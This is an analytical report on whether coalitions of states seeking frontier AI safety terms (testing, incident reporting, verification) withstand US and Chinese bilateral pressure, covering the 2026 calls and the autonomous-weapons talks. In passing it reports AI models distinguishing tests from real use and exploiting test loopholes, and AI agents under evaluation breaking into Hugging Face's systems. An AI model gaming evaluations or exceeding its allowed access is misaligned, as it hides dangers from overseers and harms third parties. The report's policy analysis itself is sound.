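# Whether coalitions of states seeking AI safety terms hold together under bilateral pressure

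## What it means for a coalition to hold

Several groups of states want international rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as compulsory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and inspection by someone other than the developer. This report calls such rules "safety terms". Most of the states asking for them have no leading AI company. The leading companies are American and Chinese, and the two governments can deal with each state separately, offering one a benefit and threatening another with a penalty. Whether a group stays together under this pressure is a question about bargaining between states that predates AI and has already arisen over shipping emissions, digital taxes, the International Criminal Court, trade and landmines.

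A coalition holds when its members keep their agreed position long enough, and in a strong enough form, to achieve their goal. Membership alone is a poor test, because a coalition can keep all its members and still achieve nothing.

### Frontier AI and the states without it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to producing images (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

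AI developers still do much of the safety testing of their own models. Twelve companies published or updated risk-management plans in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management efforts remained voluntary. They also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed until the model is on the market.

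The harm can spread beyond the developer's country. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026) that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. States with no AI industry are also exposed to this risk but have little say over it.

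This explains the demand for verification, which means having someone other than the party concerned check that it keeps its commitment. For now, outside checkers see what the developer chooses to show them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe evaluators who often have only "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo, an outside evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With full "white-box" access, an evaluator could inspect the model's internal computations and retrain it to see what it is capable of. The term "independent testing" in a treaty could cover either kind of access.

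Europe's experience in 2026 shows some of what dependence on the developer involves. In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed talks with the company. The German agency had not been able to test the model, while the British institute already had, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. As of May, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access, but Anthropic had not, even after four or five meetings, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

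Both positions then changed. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 after negotiating access, as The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had legal powers to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, though Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that it still relies partly on the companies' own definitions of what counts as safe. Britain, by contrast, was reportedly losing access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relayed reports that the institute would not get the companies' new models. A government with a large market and a statute has some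 leverage over developers, but most states that want safety terms have neither.

They also want to use the technology, which is a separate source of dependence. AMC Insights (2026), in a memo on Uppsala University's website, describes a choice between adopting foreign frontier AI, and so relying on whichever state controls it, and holding back, at the risk of falling behind economically and militarily. To avoid this choice, the memo recommends that mid-sized economies pool their resources and build competitive models together. The risk of relying on another state became concrete in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

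The American industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems, memory chips and materials. But only a few states are suppliers of this kind, and Brookings advises even them against using that position to apply pressure.

### Coalitions, dominant powers and pressure

The political scientist John Odell defines a coalition strictly, as a set of parties that explicitly coordinate among themselves and defend the same position (*Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, 2010). Under this definition, twenty governments that sign the same declaration may be a coalition, or they may simply have agreed at the time. The difference shows in whether a government consults the others when someone asks it to change the wording.

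A dominant power is a state outside the coalition that can reward or punish each member far more than the member can reward or punish it. Dominance therefore depends on whether members act alone or together. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and why this has become a global necessity*, remarks that "middle power", the usual label for a state with real economic or diplomatic weight outside the top rank, suits Canada better than Europe, because the EU and its member states would be a leading power if they were united. The United States therefore has more leverage over Germany alone than it would have over a united EU.

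Bilateral pressure is pressure that a dominant power puts on one coalition member at a time. It can be an inducement, which offers a benefit for leaving or softening the common position, or a threat of a penalty for keeping to it. Access to a model could serve as an inducement. In May 2026, Semafor reported in *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* that three Japanese banks had reportedly obtained Mythos after a meeting between the US Treasury secretary and Japan's prime minister. Nothing in that report suggests that Japan gave up a position on AI safety in exchange. As for threats, Brookings forecasts what the US government could use against a joint technology effort by middle powers: licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, security relationships, and the Section 232 trade-law framework for semiconductors.

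Inducements and threats both act on what negotiation scholars call a party's best alternative to an agreement. Odell explains that this alternative, as the party perceives it, determines the worst deal it will accept. An inducement makes leaving the coalition more attractive, while a threat makes it harder to stay. Either can sway a government whose view of AI risk has not changed. Because governments act on their perceptions, one may also yield to a penalty that nobody has mentioned, if it expects one.

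### The ladder of commitment

States can commit themselves to a common cause in very different degrees, and it helps to set these out as a ladder.

| Rung | What the state has done | What defection looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Put a leader's name to a text | Silence, or inaction |
| Common negotiating position | Agreed with others what to demand and what to refuse | A separate deal, or a softer line in the room |
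| Joint vote | Promised the others its vote | A vote against, or an abstention |
| Signed treaty | Accepted a final text, usually without yet binding itself to carry it out | Failure to ratify |
| Ratified and implemented treaty | Taken on legal duties, passed laws and paid for inspectors | Withdrawal, or laws that nobody enforces |

Defection means leaving the common position, whether openly or by abstaining, staying silent or failing to carry it out. A state that has made only a weak commitment has little to defect from. The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), involves the weakest kind of commitment, because it asks UN members to "explore" an international institution. It creates no agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight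 of frontier AI models*. A signatory could do nothing for years without breaking a promise, so the absence of defections is very little evidence of the group's strength.

The higher levels of cooperation are harder to sustain. Drawing on studies of trade talks, Odell notes that coalitions find it harder to act together when the time comes to settle, because settling requires detailed concessions and members rank those concessions differently. Twenty governments can all favour "independent testing" and discover only in the final week that they disagree about who pays for it. The order of the levels is rough, though, since voting for a non-binding resolution may be easier for a government than holding a firm line in a closed negotiation.

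A coalition's threshold is the smallest membership with which it can still achieve its aim, and it determines how many members the coalition can lose. The threshold depends on the decision rule. If decisions are made by vote, the coalition needs the required share of votes and can lose any members beyond that. If they are customarily made by consensus, even a minority can block a text it dislikes, but it cannot impose one it wants. A member whose choice decides whether the coalition succeeds is called pivotal, and is a likely target of bilateral pressure.

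### Five ways to fail

A coalition can fail because states never join or because they leave openly, which is the easiest failure to see. Members may also stay but dilute the text, withhold a vote or fall silent in the talks. Or they may sign a treaty and not implement it, which can take years to show. For example, a government might promise inspections but never pass the law that would let inspectors into a data centre.

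The effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. Suppose 12 states in a body of 20 favour a proposal and eight oppose it, but two of the supporters abstain under pressure. If the proposal needs only a majority of votes cast, it still passes by ten to eight. If it needs a majority of all members, which is 11, it fails, just as it would if the two had voted against it.

Dilution is harder to spot than defection because it can ruin a coalition without any state leaving. In a hypothetical case, ten states agree to demand that developers give an outside laboratory every frontier model, including access to its internals, 30 days before release, and that the laboratory be allowed to delay the release. Seven of the ten would form a market too large for any developer to ignore, so the threshold is seven.

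A dominant power now talks to three members. It warns the first about chip licences, offers the second early access to a new model, and reminds the third of a pending defence agreement. None leaves. The first asks its partners to change "must" to "should". The second asks that the laboratory advise on a delay instead of ordering one. The third proposes "appropriate access" instead of access to the internals. The remaining seven accept each change because they would rather have ten signatures than nine, and all ten governments sign.

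Under the original draft, a developer would have lost sole control of its release date. Under the final text, it can allow a few days of questions and answers and claim to have complied, which is close to what outside evaluators already get. If the three had walked out, the remaining seven states could have kept the original demand and still met the coalition's threshold. Accepting the weaker text was still reasonable, because with exactly seven members, one more departure would have ended the project, and a cautious negotiator may well prefer to avoid that risk.

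The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the word "appropriate" to describe evaluators' access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what the word means in practice.

A coalition can compromise without failing. Odell's *Negotiating Trade*, a study of developing countries in trade talks, treats the value of an outcome as a matter of degree and measures it mainly against the situation before the talks. A coalition that asks for 30 days of testing and accepts 20 has still gained 20 days. By that measure, the ten states in the example gained almost nothing, even though they held a signing ceremony.

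### Telling pressure from a change of mind

Suppose a government supports compulsory testing in spring, is threatened in summer and drops its support in autumn. It may have changed its position because of the threat, which is the obvious explanation, or because it lost an election, listened to a domestic company, or came to doubt that the tests work. That doubt can be reasonable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A minister could come to worry more about the first risk than the second without any foreign pressure.

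Comparing threatened states with similar unthreatened ones helps to estimate a threat's effect. Suppose a dominant power threatens 20 states and eight of them change position, while five of 20 similar states change position without any threat. This suggests that about five of the eight would have moved anyway and that the threat accounts for about three, although the comparison cannot identify which three. The estimate assumes that the two groups are alike, but dominant powers do not choose their targets at random. The comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure if they press governments that were already wavering, and understates it if they concentrate on the most determined ones.

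The count also misses governments that stayed out of the coalition because they expected a penalty, since they have no earlier position to compare with a later one. Successful threats usually leave no penalty to record because the target gives way first, so a study based only on imposed penalties would cover mostly threats that failed. Britain and France, for instance, are not among the signatories that Hindustan Times lists for the September call. Their absence could reflect pressure, disagreement, a preference for other forums or slow paperwork.

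Votes before and after a threat are the clearest evidence, provided the text stayed the same. A state that votes yes two years in a row has not held its position if the second resolution requires half as much. The timing of offers is suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into it. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June 2026 after initial opposition from France. The American directive on Anthropic's models came the same month, but that does not show why the EU joined.

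Documents are better evidence, if they were sent. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. Under the draft, a state that signed the Pax Silica Declaration could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project with no link to China. But the draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when or whether it would be sent. It is good evidence that officials considered this kind of pressure, but it doesn't show that any government yielded to it. Kazakhstan had both signed Pax Silica and joined a Chinese-led AI organisation, so it would be an informative case if it later left either one.

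Officials' accounts can fill some of the gaps, but they may be self-serving. A minister who gave way would rather say that the arguments persuaded him, and a minister facing angry voters may prefer to blame a foreign power. Such accounts are also scarce. Odell observes that insiders seldom have the inclination, liberty or time to publish what they know, and that outsiders find it virtually impossible to watch governments negotiate. Researchers therefore read archives, interview participants from several delegations and compare two or three cases closely, but most of the archives on the AI diplomacy of 2026 are still closed. A claim that pressure moved a particular state is convincing when a documented offer or threat came first, the state's position changed soon afterwards, similar states that faced no pressure kept theirs, and domestic politics offers no better explanation.

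## Who has asked for frontier AI safety terms, and who signed

Six international statements make up most of the record on frontier AI safety terms. Four came from a series of AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and two followed in the autumn of 2026. All six are shared statements, the weakest form of commitment, rather than treaties, although the latest contains a few promises specific enough for a government or a company to break. Both the signatories and the terms change from text to text, so a shorter list of names does not by itself mean that anyone left.

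### The summits, 2023 to 2026

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the EU and 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse of the technology and in unintended problems controlling it. The declaration did not set up any inspections.

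In Seoul in 2024, ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" if it helped non-state groups develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States but not China. Also in Seoul, AI companies made the Frontier Safety Commitments, which governments still cite.

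The Paris summit of February 2025 drew far more signatories but had less to do with safety. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, 58 countries backed its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. China signed, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, but the United States and Britain did not. In the passage quoted in CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, "safe" is one of seven adjectives for the kind of AI the signatories want. The more concrete results included an observatory for AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency. The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain only signs initiatives that serve its national interest, but did not specify its objection to this one.

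An opinion column, Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, dismissed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 as non-binding language that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything. AI companies at that summit also made voluntary promises to study the technology's impact. The columnist noted that the word "safety" disappeared from the summits' titles after Bletchley, and that the theme became "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Titles are weak evidence, but the Paris statement of 2025 fits the complaint. It had twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration and said much less about what frontier models might do.

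Membership also shifted. Only nine of the 27 Seoul states signed the September 2026 call, and Norway and Finland, which launched it, are not on the Seoul list. Without a stable group of signatories, defection across the series is hard to measure.

Governments at the UN have meanwhile created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel that studied the Hugging Face incident. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and the panel assesses evidence, but neither gives a government the right to inspect a model.

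### The call of September 2026

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The text released by Stubb's office carries 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Both Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed for Finland, and President Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa.

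The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse. When the Dutch government published it a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, but the count is poor evidence of this, because taking the Commission off the original 22 names and counting Finland twice also gives 21.

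The signatories make three demands, each addressed to a different party:

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks".
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
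3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a test is mandatory only if somebody can penalise a company for skipping it, and the signatories do not say who. An EU regulation, a national law or even a company's internal rule against engineers releasing untested models would fit the wording. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore all sign it, but they will have to settle the disagreement before they can negotiate a treaty.

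The signatories mention verification only in their third demand, as something a future institution might enable. They do not say what verification would check or whether inspectors could enter a data centre. They also set no capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times pointed out, so it is unclear what event would bring the states together. They do not ask developers to slow down.

Stubb and Støre would personally prefer a body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DCNews, a Romanian site relaying an interview with Politico. Stubb said they had left the institution's form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it came under the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's coolness towards the organisation. Stubb also said he expected guardrails to be in the interest of both the United States and China.

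This is a mild form of dilution. Stubb was open about wanting to attract states that had not signed, and nothing in his account suggests a threat. The dilution leaves the signatories with no agreed design to defend if someone proposes a weaker one.

They have already begun to propose different next steps. Støre told Politico that he would be glad to see the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly six days after the launch that governments should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the climate convention. A convention would be a treaty, a much stronger commitment than the text Singapore had just signed. All these ideas are compatible with a promise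 to "explore", but a group with a common negotiating position would have chosen between them.

The signatories agree more closely on the broader aim. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the reason for signing was that AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed both the call and the scientific panel's brief on loss of human control on the day the call was launched (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

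The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as countries that did not sign. Italy and Poland did not sign either. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed, so it would be wrong to count the whole Union as a supporter.

How much the gaps matter depends on what the group demands. Any group of states can share incident reports among its members. To make developers test their models, the group needs a market that developers want to sell in. The Commission's signature matters a lot for this because it already has powers over models sold in the EU. A new UN institution would need a wide majority of the 193 member states, and 20 states are about a tenth of that number.

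### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people by video on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both companies and governments signed. Stanciuc listed ten of the companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign.

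In the official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories credit the September call as part of the groundwork. They make commitments under three headings: a common framework for evaluating models, responsibility according to each party's role, and information sharing with early warning. The full wording is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is firmer than the September text in some places and much looser in others.

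| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Compliance, throughout a model's life, with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation |
| Evaluators' access | "Sufficient" to assess the risks | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice |
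| Verification | A task for the proposed institution | Named as an area that urgently needs results, with no procedure attached |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None proposed; an existing network of evaluation bodies can help |
| Capability thresholds | States convene when models cross them | None |
| Incident reports | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Signatories see value in stronger reporting between companies and governments, and in exploring a cooperation mechanism |
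| Shutdown | No provision | Developers install ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use |
| Publishing results | A general call for transparency | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a public repository |
| Liability | No provision | Laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments offer confidential channels |

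The Paris Call uses the word "verification" once, in a list of areas where the participants want quick results. Its operative clauses rely instead on independent evaluation under "competent national authorities", but do not specify which authorities those are. The American and Dutch governments could both claim the role for a model built in California and sold in Amsterdam. If it falls to the developer's home government, companies in a state that sets few standards have little to comply with, and other signatories have no means of objecting. The institution proposed in September was supposed to fill that gap.

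Developers also kept discretion over how much access to give. Their promise to support outside evaluators uses the word "appropriate" twice and refers to "existing practices and arrangements". Under this Paris wording, a company that gives an evaluator four days with a model can defend that limit as its existing practice. Under the September wording, access is sufficient if it allows the risks to be assessed, which gives evaluators a standard they can cite when they ask for more.

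This text is less precise than the other one because companies had to sign it, though the result looks like the dilution in the earlier example of ten states and a testing rule. Wider acceptance partly made up for the lost precision, since OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed up to outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms. The shutdown clause is well aimed, because a rule that began at the point of sale would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. However, the clause covers only operations within the developer's control, which leaves out copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded and run.

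Critics focused on enforcement. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked strong enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that the promises would fail without regulators to follow up on them (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raised a similar concern about the absence of signatures from the United States and China.

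The Paris Call is only a voluntary shared statement, but unlike the September call, it contains promises that outsiders can verify. By 2027, they could check whether the Dutch government has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, or whether the public repository contains any test results.

### Six signing states or nine

Official sources differ on who signed. The Dutch government's page lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada published a separate copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), Haber's Turkish report on the Canadian statement, lists six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc and BetaKit also list six, while Global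 News includes Japan among the endorsers.

The longer list may count every government that took part as a signatory. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, separates the two groups in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Citing the Élysée, it says that leaders of eight countries joined Macron's meeting: Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Britain, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Together with France, the host, these are the same countries that the Dutch list gives as signatories. Al Bayan names six signatories, the same six as the Turkish report.

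Dutch officials may therefore have copied the attendance list. Their page also differs from the other accounts in leaving out Sakana AI. Statements after the meeting also support the count of six. In Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Stubb confirms Finland's support for the declaration, whereas the British government confirms only that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Six is the better-supported number, but the Dutch page is an official record from a signatory government, so the count remains uncertain until the British, Japanese or Sierra Leonean government clarifies whether it signed.

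Either number is far below the 20 countries that signed in September, but the names of the signatories do not suggest that the group shrank under pressure. Five of the six signing states, all except France, had also signed in September. They were also the only September signatories among the countries whose leaders Al Bayan lists as taking part. So no September signatory is known to have attended the Paris meeting and refused to sign its declaration. The other 15 were not on the list of participants, which does not show whether Macron invited them or whether any declined.

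The European Commission's absence is the most surprising. Al Bayan noted that no EU official took part, despite the EU's role in writing common rules. The French president may have wanted a text that American companies would sign and so left out the body that regulates them, or there may have been a scheduling conflict. No evidence links the absence to a foreign government.

The drop from 20 to six is not evidence of defection, because Macron did not offer the same text to the same 20 governments. He offered a different text, with companies present, and the declaration remains open to new signatories.

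### American and Chinese reasons for staying out

American officials object to the principle of international oversight. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, The Irish Times reported. Two days after the launch of the September call, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The kind of body Stubb and Støre want would presumably count as global governance.

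Trump gave a more practical reason after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that week. The two agreed on a hotline for serious AI incidents and little else. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters. He was talking about cooperation with China, and none of these remarks is a direct reply to the September call, but they suggest two different motives. A government that refuses oversight because it is ahead might reconsider if its lead shrank or a rival accepted the same inspections, but neither change would give a government that objects to global governance in principle a reason to do so.

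The Paris Call proposed no new institution and kept oversight with national authorities, so it lacked the feature that Kratsios had attacked. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States still did not sign. Leaving out a new institution was evidently not enough to win an American signature, though American officials may have had a narrower complaint about the wording.

China's position is less clear. It signed neither text, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that states should "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". The Irish Times concluded that Beijing, unlike Washington, does not oppose oversight of AI within the UN. Fu did not explain in his remarks why China had not signed. He did attack "exclusive small circles" in technology, but he was referring to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

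A "consensus-based" framework could not impose verification on China against its will. China also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, and may prefer that rules develop there. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times on the September summit, argues that China also has a commercial motive to resist a slowdown. China is closing the gap in AI models and building power stations faster than the United States, the article says, so a slowdown now would freeze it in second place. The Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's appeal to pace AI development as fearmongering. The commercial argument applies to slowing down, which the September signatories did not request, and is weaker as an objection to testing.

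There is hardly any dispute about the slogans, but disagreement begins when someone proposes to check compliance. Xi says that AI must always be under human control, and the signatories of the September call use almost the same phrase.

The United States and China have both signed statements about AI risk that required little of them. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and China signed at Bletchley and at the 2025 Paris summit. Their refusal in the autumn of 2026 may therefore have more to do with the proposed institution, the sponsors or the timing than with the risks described.

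### After the Paris Call

Britain did not sign the September call, but it moved closer to Norway, one of the call's sponsors, within days of the Paris meeting. On 12 November, ministers from the two countries agreed to look for ways their AI governance initiatives could support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also covers the exchange of testing methods between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The ministers committed only to "explore" these areas, but this kind of contact between governments could help the call's signatories reach a common position.

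Three days later, three of the September signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were among nine partners that signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains with the United States under Pax Silica (A News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the next week, which would bring the number of parties to both the declaration and the September call to six of the call's 21. The declaration covers dependence on foreign suppliers, technology protection and infrastructure, and A News reported no condition about safety terms. The two commitments are compatible, at least as long as Washington does not apply the draft State Department letter's rule against joining initiatives that conflict with American ones.

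Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would suit Støre, who wants a smaller forum. It would also put the September demands before a group that works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. The United States can keep a proposal to explore a new institution out of the G20's final text on its own, whereas the General Assembly can pass a resolution to explore one over its objection.

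## The states seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, nine years before the Bletchley summit on frontier AI. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. That person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator decides on targets and the use of force, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

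Most states say they want rules for autonomous weapons and have voted for resolutions on the subject by margins of more than 25 to one, but they still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block what every other country accepts, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) points out. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly done so.

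It blamed the same four states when the convention's review conference of December 2021 failed to open negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), 40 states had by then called for new law, including China, which wanted to restrict only the weapons' use. The conference settled for ten days of further talks in 2022. The United States suggested working on a voluntary code of conduct instead, but found little support.

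A group of governmental experts kept working on a draft, and in September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced that all 128 states had agreed on a text (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). The text set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Reaching agreement required concessions. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

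### Who belongs to the coalition

The number of states in favour of a treaty depends on what counts as support. Human Rights Watch put it at more than 120 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, counted more than 95 that spoke up for a treaty at the November 2026 conference. Neither group of states is a coalition in Odell's sense, since many of these governments have only expressed a similar opinion.

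Smaller groups of states come closer to acting as a coalition. Austria introduced the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject with 30 co-sponsors, and in September of that year 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)). Before the 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed opening negotiations (Associated Press, in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). They wanted to finish within a year. Their common negotiating position was a stronger commitment than any shared statement on frontier AI. Of the seven, only Ireland also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026, so the two causes have largely separate leaders.

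### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty have used the General Assembly to show their numbers, because it decides by vote. Each autumn its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a text, and the full Assembly votes again in December. The requests in these texts changed from year to year.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining | Main step |
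|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Not yet available | Negotiation of an instrument |

The dip in the committee's 2025 figure reflects lower turnout more than a change of opinion. That year 169 states voted, against 177 in each of the other years, and the share in favour stayed between 91 and 93 per cent throughout. Support therefore held up in 2026 even though the supporters were now asking for negotiations.

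The sponsors had avoided that demand in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes the omission to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. The sponsors didn't need consensus and had the votes to pass a stronger text, but they weakened it anyway, presumably because they wanted the main military powers to take part. The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024, but it voted against an almost equally mild text a year later.

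The United States made the most important switch of the period. The German newspaper nd listed it among the supporters in the 2023 committee vote (*Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*). By the Assembly's vote of December 2025, it had joined Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposition (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Israel and North Korea had both abstained in 2023, and North Korea moved to opposition in 2024. In October 2026, all six opponents except Burundi voted no again (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

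Other states moved the opposite way. India and Mali opposed the first resolution and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's list of the 2023 votes. None of the three opposed or abstained in 2025, so each either voted yes or did not vote. Türkiye, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in both years.

The American switch is a rough test of whether allies defer to Washington, because they could see its new position. Hardly any followed. Poland and Türkiye were the only NATO members to abstain in December 2025, and Türkiye had also abstained when the United States was still voting yes. Belgium and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, co-sponsored the text. The test is limited because an ally risks little by voting for a non-binding resolution, and Washington may not have asked its allies for anything.

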